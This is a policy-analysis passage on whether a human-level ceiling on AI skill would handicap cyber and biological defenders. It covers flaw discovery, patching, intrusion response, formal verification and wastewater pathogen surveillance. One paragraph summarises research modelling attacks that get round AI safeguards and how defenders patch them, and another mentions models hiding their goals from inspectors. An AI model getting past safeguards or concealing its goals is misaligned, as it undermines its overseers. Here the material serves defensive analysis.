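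This matters most for attackers who weigh costs against rewards. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker stops searching once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches vr/c, where v is the attacker's gain for each unit of time the flaw stays usable, r is how productive its search is, and c is the cost of the search. Faster repair can therefore deter a criminal who expects a modest profit, but it is unlikely to deter a terrorist who places an enormous value on one success.

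### Why a ceiling may help defenders here

Attackers and defenders race to find the same flaws, and their skill determines which flaws both can find. As AI improves, it can find flaws that no earlier system or person could, so defenders have to search the same software again. Under a ceiling, nobody who obeys it can find a flaw that is beyond a top expert. Each repair permanently takes one of the remaining flaws away from attackers, as Schneier (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. Defenders could then work through a fixed set of flaws. This benefit is an inference, but two sets of results bear on it.

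Majumdar and Chavan study attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Suppose there are N possible attacks, the defender has at least a probability ε of finding any given working attack in each round of testing, and repairs work and are never undone by later updates. The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most N(1−ε)^t. With a thousand attacks and ε at 5 percent, 231 rounds are enough for the defender to be 99 percent confident of having stopped them all. With ten thousand attacks, 277 rounds are enough, so ten times as many attacks require only about 20 percent more rounds. If the set keeps growing, the defender still stops each particular attack eventually, but at any moment some other attack may work. In their paper, the set grows because AI systems accept longer inputs. Attackers' rising skill would presumably have the same effect.

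Lohn and Jackson come closer to addressing a skill ceiling because they separate the speed of a search from its creativity, and a human-level ceiling limits creativity but allows more speed. They model the number of new flaws found per week as C × t^(−α), where C is the initial rate, t is the time in weeks and α measures how quickly the rate falls. For fuzzing, a fast but crude method that feeds a program randomly altered inputs, α is between 2 and 4, and new finds run out within months. For the people who report flaws to companies for rewards, α is about 0.4 for the group as a whole, and the finds continue for years. Lohn and Jackson conclude that speed is better than creativity for cleaning up a program before release. More creative tools could even be counterproductive, since they keep turning up new flaws.

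The same numbers also weaken the argument, because a fixed set of flaws can still be very large. With the values Lohn and Jackson estimate for people (C = 6 and α = 0.4), the formula gives about 97 flaws in one program in the first year and about 416 over ten years. They see no sign that people are running out of flaws to find. A ceiling at the level of top experts may therefore leave defenders with more flaws than they can work through during the plateau. Only evidence from real software can settle whether it would.

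It is also hard to tell how much of the growth in findable flaws comes from rising skill. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that an earlier Claude Opus model found 22 security flaws in the browser Firefox, and that Mythos Preview helped to find 271. Mythos may have reached flaws that the weaker model could not, but *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it found a lot of easy ones, and that flaws are often simple to spot for anyone who reads the right piece of code. If so, the earlier model might have found many of the 271 with more copies and more time, and the set of findable flaws grew by less than the difference between the two counts. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns of a "discovery boom" as models uncover flaws that have built up over years. A ceiling on skill would come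 too late to prevent the boom caused by the last models before it, but it would prevent the next one.

Another drawback of capping AI at human level is that flaws only a superhuman system could find would stay in the software. They would do no harm unless someone exceeded the cap.

### New code, single successes and thinly spread defenders

Programmers keep adding flaws, so the set of flaws is not completely fixed even under a ceiling on skill. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated search to favor defenders decisively only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones arrive. AI could make it harder to keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) relays a forecast that AI will bring more products to defend, and more complex ones. Schneier considers most of the software that AI writes on demand today full of flaws, though he expects it to improve. A ceiling on skill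 does not limit how much code the copies write. Updates can also undo old repairs, which Majumdar and Chavan's result assumes never happens.

Suppose ten new flaws a month reach users in the illustration above. The attacker can use each one for about 0.8 months on average, and so has about eight usable flaws at any time. Quadrupling both sides' copies barely changes that number. But whoever writes the code can search it before anyone else sees it, when users have no patch to install. Four months of searching at the defender's original rate removes 98 percent of the flaws and leaves the attacker with an average of 0.15 usable flaws. Four times as many copies could do the same work in one month, so extra copies can make up for a lack of time before release.

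A defender with a 98 percent chance of repairing each flaw first may still be breached, because the defender has to repair every flaw and an attacker may need only one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) includes this among nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers. In the illustration, a defender with a four-month start has an 85 percent chance of making every repair first if there are ten flaws and a 19 percent chance if there are a hundred, assuming the flaws are independent. With a seven-month start, the chance for a hundred flaws rises to 92 percent. Four and seven months are the two ends of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail in cyber skills. The search rates are invented, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that a few months' difference in the defender's lead could matter a great deal.

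Lohn also lists nine arguments for defenders, one of which is that attackers must get through every defense. If a company has three layers of protection with ten flaws each, and the defender has a four-month start, the attacker has about a 0.4 percent chance of getting a usable flaw in all three layers. That figure again assumes independence, and a stolen administrator's password might open all three at once. Another argument on the list is resilience, since a company that can restore its systems from backups survives a successful attack. The argument that attackers need only one success is much stronger when the damage is permanent, as with an engineered pandemic.

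Defenders together can usually run more copies than attackers, but they have to spread them over many targets. If defenders have a hundred times as many copies as one attacker and divide them evenly among a thousand programs, each program gets a tenth as many copies as the attacker can concentrate on the one it chooses. The defenders then find a given flaw in that program before the attacker does only one time in eleven, even without counting any delay.

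Whether defenders face a thousand separate searches depends on how much they share. Schneier points out that attackers can spread the effort of finding a flaw over many victims, because the same flaw often works against all of them. Defenders can do the same by pooling what they find. One thorough search of a widely used program protects everybody who installs the repair. Pooling works poorly for organizations that run a lot of homegrown software, which, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, need to invest in their own defense. Schneier sees one advantage for them in that outsiders usually cannot obtain custom code to study.

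### Where numbers cannot replace skill

Extra copies help most when each copy has some chance of success and success is easy to check. If one attempt succeeds 1 percent of the time, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and five hundred have a 99 percent chance. If no copy can do the task, more attempts don't help. Kimi K3's failures in the Chrome test may be an example, although a larger budget might have changed the result.

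Copies of one model are also less independent than this calculation assumes. Lohn and Jackson's figure for people describes a crowd with different training and habits. Even such a crowd, with α at 0.4, finds only about four times as many flaws in ten times as many attempts. A million copies of the same model may all miss the same flaw. This similarity hurts defenders who want to find every flaw, but it also makes attackers more predictable. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Under a ceiling, a defender could run the same open-weight model that attackers use and repair the flaws it finds.

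In some attacks, each attempt also raises the risk of discovery. Lohn and Jackson modeled phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick employees into giving them access to a network. More messages make it more likely that somebody clicks, but also that somebody raises the alarm. With messages of ordinary quality, the attackers' chance of getting in undetected peaks at 28 percent with 26 messages, then falls as they send more. If AI writes as persuasively as a person who tailors each message to its target, the chance reaches 84 percent with nine messages. Attackers would still have AI that writes this well under a human-level cap. In the model, the chance falls back to 28 percent if defenders' software learns to recognize a quarter of these messages.

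Skill also affects how much defenders gain from each attack they find. Majumdar and Chavan compare blocking attacks one at a time with fixing a cause that many attacks share. Suppose a thousand attacks fall into fifty equal families, each with a shared cause, and each test turns up one attack at random. A defender who blocks only the attack found needs about 7,500 tests on average to stop them all, while one who can fix the shared cause each time needs about 225. The less skilled defender would have to run 33 times as many copies to finish as quickly. A human-level cap would rule out only those shared-cause fixes that no living expert could devise.

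Extra copies help least when nobody can check the result. An exploit either works or fails, so a thousand copies can try different ideas and keep whatever works. There is no test that simple for whether a model is hiding its goals, and if a thousand copies of one inspector all miss the same sign, the developer learns no more than from a single copy.

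## Cyber defense: finding flaws, repairing them and installing the repairs

A software flaw stays dangerous until somebody has found it, confirmed that it is real and serious (triage), written a repair, checked that the repair breaks nothing else, and installed it on every machine that runs the program. The patch delay is the time between a defender finding the flaw and the repair being installed on the machines at risk. The race model for a single flaw treated that delay as one number, but AI has greatly shortened some of these steps and barely shortened others. Most of the steps that remain slow are slow for reasons other than a lack of skill.

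### Finding flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about fifty organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that these partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws.

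Those are a company's figures about its own product, but an earlier public contest supports the same conclusion. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defense research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automatic systems to search real open-source programs to which the organizers had added flaws. The systems found 54 of the added flaws and repaired 43 of them. A repair took about 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not known about.

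The skill that the remaining flaws demand is harder to judge. In October 2026 several groups disclosed PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. An outsider could use them to take over a server. In Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), Wiz, a Google-owned security company that was one of the finders, said that the underlying flaws had been in the code for decades, but that exploiting them took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED, researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 and judged them too complex to exploit. One Wiz researcher said that no human attacker could have used them.

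If he is right, a strict human-level ceiling would have kept attackers from obtaining PHP2Shell. But Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web* reports that Wiz also said one researcher with AI did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. Many human-level copies could easily do that much work. If so, the AI contributed persistence and low cost more than unmatched skill, and attackers could still have found the flaws under a ceiling. This second explanation seems more likely, since the first exploits came partly from human expertise, and a researcher at Calif, the security company that built them, warned that no model finds every flaw "with simple prompts".

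At this stage, superhuman skill would help only with flaws that no number of expert-level copies could find, and those flaws stay harmless as long as attackers' AI is also held at human level.

For a long plateau, it matters more whether the findable flaws run out. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tracked flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent over time, which suggests that the supply was shrinking. It shrank slowly, however, and 62 percent of all the flaws reported during the study were in code that dated from its start.

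A repair also does more good if attackers would have found the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), at the RAND Corporation, studied a stock of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover only about 5.7 percent of such a stock within a year. AI may raise that figure. Calif had working exploits for PHP2Shell in early August, and OpenAI and Wiz each found the flaws independently before the disclosure on 21 October. One famous case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that searchers with similar models tend to find the same flaws.

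Jake Williams, a security consultant, told WIRED that more old bugs would surface but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". But two days after the PHP repair came out, Cloudflare reported a related flaw in the fully patched versions.

### Turning a finding into a repair

Anthropic's open-source figures show how far repair lagged behind discovery on 22 May 2026. The numbers below cover only flaws that Mythos Preview or a later check rated high or critical.

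| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers found to be real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported to the programs' maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers repaired | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers asked it to. Anthropic knew of repairs for only 14 percent of the 530, partly because little time had passed. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days while the maintainers work on it, and much of that period remained. Anthropic also thinks it missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. It still calls the backlog a problem. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

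In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check it. Anthropic withholds them because attackers could use the details of any flaw that hasn't been repaired. Until it publishes them, outsiders can't tell how many of the 6,202 matter.

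Human-level copies are well suited to triage because the result is easy to check. The security firms reproduced each flaw before anyone reported it. An AI could reproduce thousands of flaws in parallel, which would spare maintainers the many worthless AI-written bug reports that Anthropic says they have been receiving.

Writing repairs often takes little extra skill. Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers in spring 2026, and within three weeks Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, had helped to repair over 2,100 flaws. That is 28 times as many as the 75 above, though the comparison is rough because the 2,100 include flaws of any severity. Anthropic says the difference is largely because the businesses were repairing their own code, while the open-source repairs had to go through volunteers who learned of each flaw from a stranger.

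A maintainer who accepts a bad change may break thousands of programs that depend on their software, so they must read and understand the change first. A superhuman system would write better repairs, but it would not make reviewing them much faster unless people trusted it without checking. Paying for more maintainers and giving each one an AI assistant would probably help more.

Testing is the job where greater skill might help most. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wants research into how to prove that a supposedly low-risk change really is low risk. In two of his examples, reported in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, an AI might analyze traffic logs to establish that an organization knows every route by which its clients connect, or take a program apart to list every network call it could make.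 Owners with such proof could install repairs at once. Human-level copies can do part of this by building a replica of the system and trying the repair there thousands of times. They would do worse with undocumented systems that nobody can replicate, where a superhuman analyst could make a real difference.

### Installing the repair

The finders of PHP2Shell had about eleven weeks between the first working exploits and the public repair. During that time, Wiz, Calif, OpenAI and the PHP team measured the size of the problem and checked the patches. Cloudflare switched on filters against the attack about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. It saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day.

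The official repair covered only PHP 8.2 and newer. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that this left out over a third of PHP websites. Adapted repairs for some older versions began to appear the same day, but by one estimate more than 800,000 internet hosts ran versions so old that they would never get one.

The extent of the damage is unclear. Amazon's security team said attackers were exploiting the flaws broadly, but WIRED reported on 24 October that the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the updates, though even a precautionary shutdown harms the people who use a service.

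For software in general, exploitation has been getting faster for years, and much of the speedup came before AI could have contributed significantly. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, put the average time from a patch to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reports a 2025 NCSC warning that AI could cut the interval from days to hours.

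Owners are much slower to install repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. A business that takes the full two weeks is exposed for nine days if attackers need five days to write an exploit, and for almost all fourteen if they need an hour. If it installed updates within a day, it would be safe from attackers who need five days and exposed for less than a day to those who need an hour. Attackers can use human-level AI to remove nearly all of their own delay, but defenders also have to reduce the delays caused by approval meetings, maintenance schedules and old equipment.

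A superhuman system would add little here. Human-level AI could already rewrite an old website for a current version of PHP, which is tedious but not deep, and software that updates itself needs no decision from its owner. If developers search code and repair its flaws before release, users don't have to install those repairs later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives the example of Google, which used AI to find a flaw in the database program SQLite and had it repaired before the faulty version came out.

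### Detecting and containing intruders

When prevention fails, the defender still has some time. An intruder usually gets into one machine or account, then looks for passwords that open others. Breakout time is the interval between this first intrusion and the intruder reaching a second machine or gaining higher privileges on the network. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an essay by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, points out that breakout times were falling steadily before generative AI came into wide use.

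The essay also explains why faster detection may not help. After an alarm, a team decides whether it is genuine and declares an incident, other departments discuss what to do, and somebody finally isolates the machine and replaces the stolen passwords. The whole process can take days. If the last step alone takes 30 minutes, the response is too slow to stop an average human intruder, even if an AI with superhuman judgment handles the alarm in a millisecond. A company would gain more by letting software isolate suspicious machines without human approval, and more still by not leaving powerful passwords where an intruder can find them.

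MalwareTech doubts that AI attackers are much of a threat, partly because of AISI's early tests on simulated networks (cyber ranges). In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed one 32-step range, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had deliberately made it vulnerable. MalwareTech puts the price at roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough for a criminal to hire several people.

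That argument soon became outdated. AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately built way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

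If top human hackers could break into Zero Energy given enough time, a human-level ceiling would permit AI that could do the same cheaply. If they could not, the strict rule would ban both Astra models. Either way, the published results measure attacks with no active defender, so they can't show how human-level attackers would fare against human-level AI that watched the network and was free to act.

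Defenders know their own network, which gives them one advantage that doesn't require superior intelligence. They can plant decoys, such as a false password or a server that no employee has any reason to touch, so that any contact with one is a reliable sign of an intruder. Attackers would presumably train or instruct their models to be wary of such traps. But a model held at human level can't tell that a password is false if the defender has made it look like the real ones, and more thought won't necessarily help.

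### Whether attackers can use AI more freely

Chismon thinks attackers have the advantage even when both sides have the same AI. His September post for the NCSC, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. Martin (2026) sets out the rest of the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or fails, and a failed attempt has few consequences. Defense often has no such signal. Defenders also act on live systems, where a faulty patch or firewall rule can stop the business just as an attack would. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which removes most of the speed AI offers.

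None of these steps depends on how clever the AI is. A board that won't let human-level software change the firewall may well refuse a superhuman system too, unless the system can prove the change is harmless. So if Chismon is right, attackers gain from AI parity, but the human-level limit is not the main reason, and lifting it would help defenders less than one might expect.

Chismon's argument also applies less to work done before release. A developer can let thousands of copies of an AI attack a test version of a program without breaking anything for customers. Chismon accepts that searching for flaws this way carries fewer risks.

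Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs disputes the claim that attackers can act freely. He argues in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* that an attacker whose AI hits the wrong target or leaves evidence risks arrest, while an engineer whose AI breaks a firewall does not. This is a good argument about ordinary criminals, but it is much weaker for a state that protects its hackers or a terrorist who expects to be caught. Krell suggests that organizations approve low-risk, reversible actions in advance, once somebody has tested how to undo them. Defenders could adopt that rule with the AI they have now.

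The record of real attacks does not clearly support either side. Martin noted in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have been ahead, or attackers may have lacked good models. In November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a rise in attacks. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays TechCrunch, attackers used free tools meant for testing one's own security to break into organizations and disrupt their work. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that they ran these tools on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

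The attackers tried weak passwords on systems open to the internet and abused badly protected connections between programs. They did not use new flaws, or even known flaws that owners had failed to patch. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that, according to the NCSC's annual review, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began with intruders exploiting a public-facing application, tricking an employee, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service. A superhuman flaw-finder would not protect against guessed passwords. But attackers choose the easiest way in, so they might turn to subtler flaws once companies had fixed the obvious ones.

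Lohn declines to pick a winner between attackers and defenders. Two of his arguments for attackers, that defenders need reliability and have heavier bureaucracies, resemble Chismon's. His arguments for defenders include their ability to shape the systems on which the fight takes place and to observe their own networks. AI strengthens some of these advantages and weakens others, and he calls his assessments preliminary. He considers expert-level AI separately from AI that breaks present limits, a distinction that fits a human-level ceiling well, and he treats who has access as a separate question.

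*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that an average across all defenders hides the most exposed ones. Heavy investment on both sides may eventually favor defense, but that result assumes that defenders invest. Many companies run old software and have few security staff, and in the same British survey only 40 percent of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They have escaped the consequences because skilled attackers are scarce and a small company isn't worth a week of an expert's time.

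Cheap AI changes that. Suppose an attack has a one-in-ten chance of earning $20,000, so it is worth $2,000 on average. An attacker who had to pay $5,000 for skilled labor would leave the company alone, but one who could pay $50 for an AI would attack it and a thousand others like it, even if the AI were no better than the person it replaced. A ceiling on AI skill would therefore not protect these companies, and more of them would become worth attacking each year as the price of human-level AI fell during a plateau.

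Early access to the best models helps them only indirectly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced early access for about 150 more organizations in June, a small number even if everyone uses their software. Others can sometimes defend a company that does nothing for itself. Cloudflare's filters blocked known PHP2Shell attacks for websites whose owners may never have heard of the flaw. The protection was incomplete, and the PHP project warned users not to rely on temporary measures. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that companies will spend more on security once attacks have hurt them. That would make use of the plateau's extra time, but only after a good deal of damage.

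### Proving that software is correct

A superhuman system might let defenders stop finding and fixing flaws one by one. It could rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of error, or use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those no tester or attacker has thought of.

People have done this for small programs. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code, or 2.3 person-years per thousand lines. At that rate a program of ten million lines would need 23,000 person-years, so almost nobody tries this for programs that large.

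A thousand human-level copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 expert-years of work in a year and finish in a little over two years. A million copies at a hundred times human speed would need about two hours. Two hours is unrealistic because some steps have to wait for others, and a large, tangled program is harder to verify per line than a small one designed to be verified. But even if the work took a hundred times more effort, the million copies would finish in about eight days, while the thousand would take 230 years. The time needed therefore depends heavily on how many copies the rules and the budget allow.

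Verification also suits copies because a simple program can check each finished proof, so nobody has to trust the copy that wrote it. A copy's mistakes only waste computing time. Most proofs about ordinary software are probably long and intricate but don't require a brilliant new idea. If so, a ceiling on skill would mainly make verification slower and more expensive for defenders. This is an inference from the seL4 figures and from how proof checkers work, since nobody has yet verified a codebase of ten million lines this way.

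Running more copies of an AI helps less with writing the specification, which states what the program should do. A proof that a program meets the wrong specification protects nobody. Old programs have thousands of undocumented behaviors that other programs rely on. An AI can list these behaviors and ask which ones to keep, but people have to decide. The seL4 proof also assumed, among other things, that the hardware works correctly. A superhuman system might spot more of the gaps in a specification than experts would, which is probably the best remaining argument for superhuman AI in cyber defense.

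Operators still have to install the new program on their machines. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* grants that some well-equipped companies may verify all their software, but argues that most companies are not in that position. A website that still runs PHP 5 has missed a decade of updates, and it would not get a verified PHP 9 any sooner. Even a perfectly verified login page will let in an attacker who has stolen a valid password.

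Defenders would get the most from verification by starting with components that many products share. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. Human-level copies could plausibly verify a library of that size within a plateau. But each device would be protected only after its manufacturer sent out the new version, which some manufacturers never do.

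## Biological defense: detection, countermeasures and physical protection

A manufacturer can copy a software fix to a million machines for almost nothing, but somebody has to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. Meanwhile, the outbreak grows without further effort from the attacker. For these reasons, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Capping AI at human level would add to that advantage only where a shortage of intelligence, human or artificial, slows defenders down, and most of their delays have other causes.

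### From a sample to an alarm

PCR, the usual laboratory test for a virus, uses probes that bind only to genetic sequences its makers chose in advance, so it can easily miss a new pathogen. *Metagenomics*, a post from SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds early-warning systems for pandemics, gives the example of a new strain of mpox. The outbreak began in September 2023 and scientists identified the strain in January 2024, but nobody published a validated PCR test for it until that August.

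Metagenomic surveillance means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, to find pathogens without knowing in advance which to look for. A laboratory extracts the DNA and RNA, breaks them into short fragments and reads the order of the bases in each fragment. Software compares these sequences with databases of known organisms and flags the ones that match a dangerous pathogen or look engineered. Experts examine the flagged sequences, and health officials decide what to do.

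With fewer wastewater sampling sites, an outbreak can spread further before it reaches one. The largest public collection of untargeted wastewater data comes from CASPER, an American network to which SecureBio belongs. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples that CASPER collected over two years from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4 percent of the US population. Wider coverage depends mostly on funding. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), about $360 million a year in federal funding had supported some 1,500 sites for genomic surveillance of all kinds, which covered roughly 45 percent of the population. The center wants the government to restore that level of funding.

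Sequencing depth, the number of reads per sample, determines how rare a pathogen can be and still be detected. Human viruses make up a tiny part of sewage. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which fewer than 0.6 percent of reads came from viruses, even after the laboratory filtered out much of the bacterial material. Most sewage viruses infect bacteria or plants. CASPER therefore reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample.

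SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains how to work out how much sequencing a wastewater monitoring system needs. Researchers first estimate what share of reads comes from a virus when 1 percent of the population has it. Suppose that share is one in a hundred million. A billion read pairs then contain about ten from the virus at 1 percent and about one when 0.1 percent of people have it. At 0.01 percent, only about one sample in ten contains any. The laboratory has to sequence ten times as many read pairs to detect an outbreak a tenth of the size.

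That is affordable. *NAO Updates, July 2025*, from SecureBio's detection program, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, reports that the cheaper of two sequencing technologies costs about $3 per billion bases. CASPER's read pairs average about 300 bases, so sequencing a sample to a billion pairs would cost around $900, and sequencing it ten times deeper would cost around $9,000.

Choosing better samples can partly replace sequencing depth. In *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, McLaren (2026) notes that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the virus than on who is sampled. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads from aircraft toilets than from city sewage, though SecureBio calls that result preliminary. SecureBio also collects nasal swabs in Boston and had gathered over 16,000 by March 2026.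 CASPER had detected measles 21 times by then, including a single case among more than a million people, but nobody has counted the cases it missed.

Turnaround is the time from taking a sample to having a usable result. SecureBio currently needs about fourteen days. CASPER's fastest detection, of measles in March 2026, took seven. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut turnaround to three days within a year. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, automated laboratory work and better data handling, and little from new research. For hospital patients, *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* reports that metagenomic results take from twelve hours to several days, and identifies sample preparation as the main bottleneck.

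Only the last stage, judging whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, depends mainly on intelligence. SecureBio already gives leading AI models the flagged reads, a search tool for genetic databases and clear criteria. The models settle the obvious cases, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80 percent. Human-level AI could presumably take over the rest and review far more reads than people ever will.

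Sequences that resemble nothing in the databases are harder to identify. *METAGENE-1* (2025) presents an AI model that has learned what wastewater normally contains and measures how unusual a new sequence is. In an early test with 5,000 sequences from each source, it clearly separated ordinary wastewater from human DNA, mouse DNA and random strings. But detecting unusual sequences is not enough to identify dangerous ones, because sewage is full of harmless microbes that nobody has described.

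A superhuman system might look at a few fragments of an unknown virus and tell whether it could spread between people. No expert can do that reliably, so a strict ceiling would deny defenders a useful tool. Human-level copies could get to much the same answer by a slower route. They could track every unexplained sequence at every site and raise an alarm about any that kept doubling in several cities, whatever it encoded. This needs more samples and some extra days, since a trend takes several measurements to establish. (It is an inference, and nobody has shown that it works at national scale.)

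Someone also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes a false alarm from 2025. A contractor found pieces of the coronavirus's spike protein together with apparently synthetic sequences in a sample of American wastewater. Just before a holiday weekend, it reported that it could not rule out something malicious. The report was full of jargon and did not explain how or why the sample was taken. Experts took several days to establish that the material had got into the sample during sequencing.

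Human-level AI might have explained that finding within hours, but it would not have settled who had the authority to act on it or how sure they needed to be. The center recommends that officials agree beforehand on levels of concern and how to respond at each. It contrasts two American programs. BioWatch, which detects airborne biological attacks, has drawn criticism for two decades, and local officials lost trust in it because of its false positives. PulseNet, which traces food poisoning, introduced genome sequencing together with common methods and trained staff, and the center credits it with preventing an estimated 270,000 illnesses.

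### What an earlier alarm buys

If infections double every three days, a system that is ten times as sensitive detects the outbreak at a tenth of the size. That is about ten days earlier, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. Faster handling can save as much time. If SecureBio cuts its turnaround from fourteen days to three, it gains eleven days, in which such an outbreak would grow almost thirteenfold.

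Those ten days cover little of the wait for a vaccine. A countermeasure that takes 100 days arrives after about 33 potential doublings. Starting from one infection, 33 doublings would produce more infections than there are people on Earth, so by then the outbreak will have peaked or people will have contained it by other means. Raising the alarm earlier or later makes little difference. From a thousand infections, reaching everybody takes only another 23 doublings, or 69 days.

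Detection can give responders time to use measures that work immediately, such as isolating patients, tracing their contacts, restricting travel and handing out masks. Contact tracers may be able to handle a hundred infections in one city but would fail with a thousand. Detection is also more useful when the pathogen spreads slowly. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981. If infections double once a year, a system ten times as sensitive detects the outbreak more than three years earlier.

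A RAND Corporation simulation supports this. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of protecting a deployed military force: continuous environmental sampling, wearable sensors, and watching for symptoms. Each used metagenomic sequencing to identify the pathogen. For a pathogen like the original coronavirus, environmental sampling improved detection most, followed by wearable sensors. Both lost much of their advantage over watching for symptoms when the disease spread very easily, became infectious quickly or made nearly everyone visibly ill.

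In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes a national detection system for the United States that would cost up to $100 million a year. The most expensive part, at $44 million, would test nasal swabs from 20 airports within a day. In his simulations, it detects a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015 percent of air travelers are infected. Grimm worked for SecureBio's program when he wrote this, so he has an interest in the proposal, and nobody has tested the estimate in practice. But even at several times the price, the system would cost far less than a pandemic, and it needs no AI beyond human level.

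### Screening orders for DNA

Screening DNA orders is meant to keep an attacker from making a pathogen, while surveillance can help only after one has begun to spread. Companies that make DNA on request compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Most biologists buy DNA this way, so the companies are well placed to notice a suspicious request.

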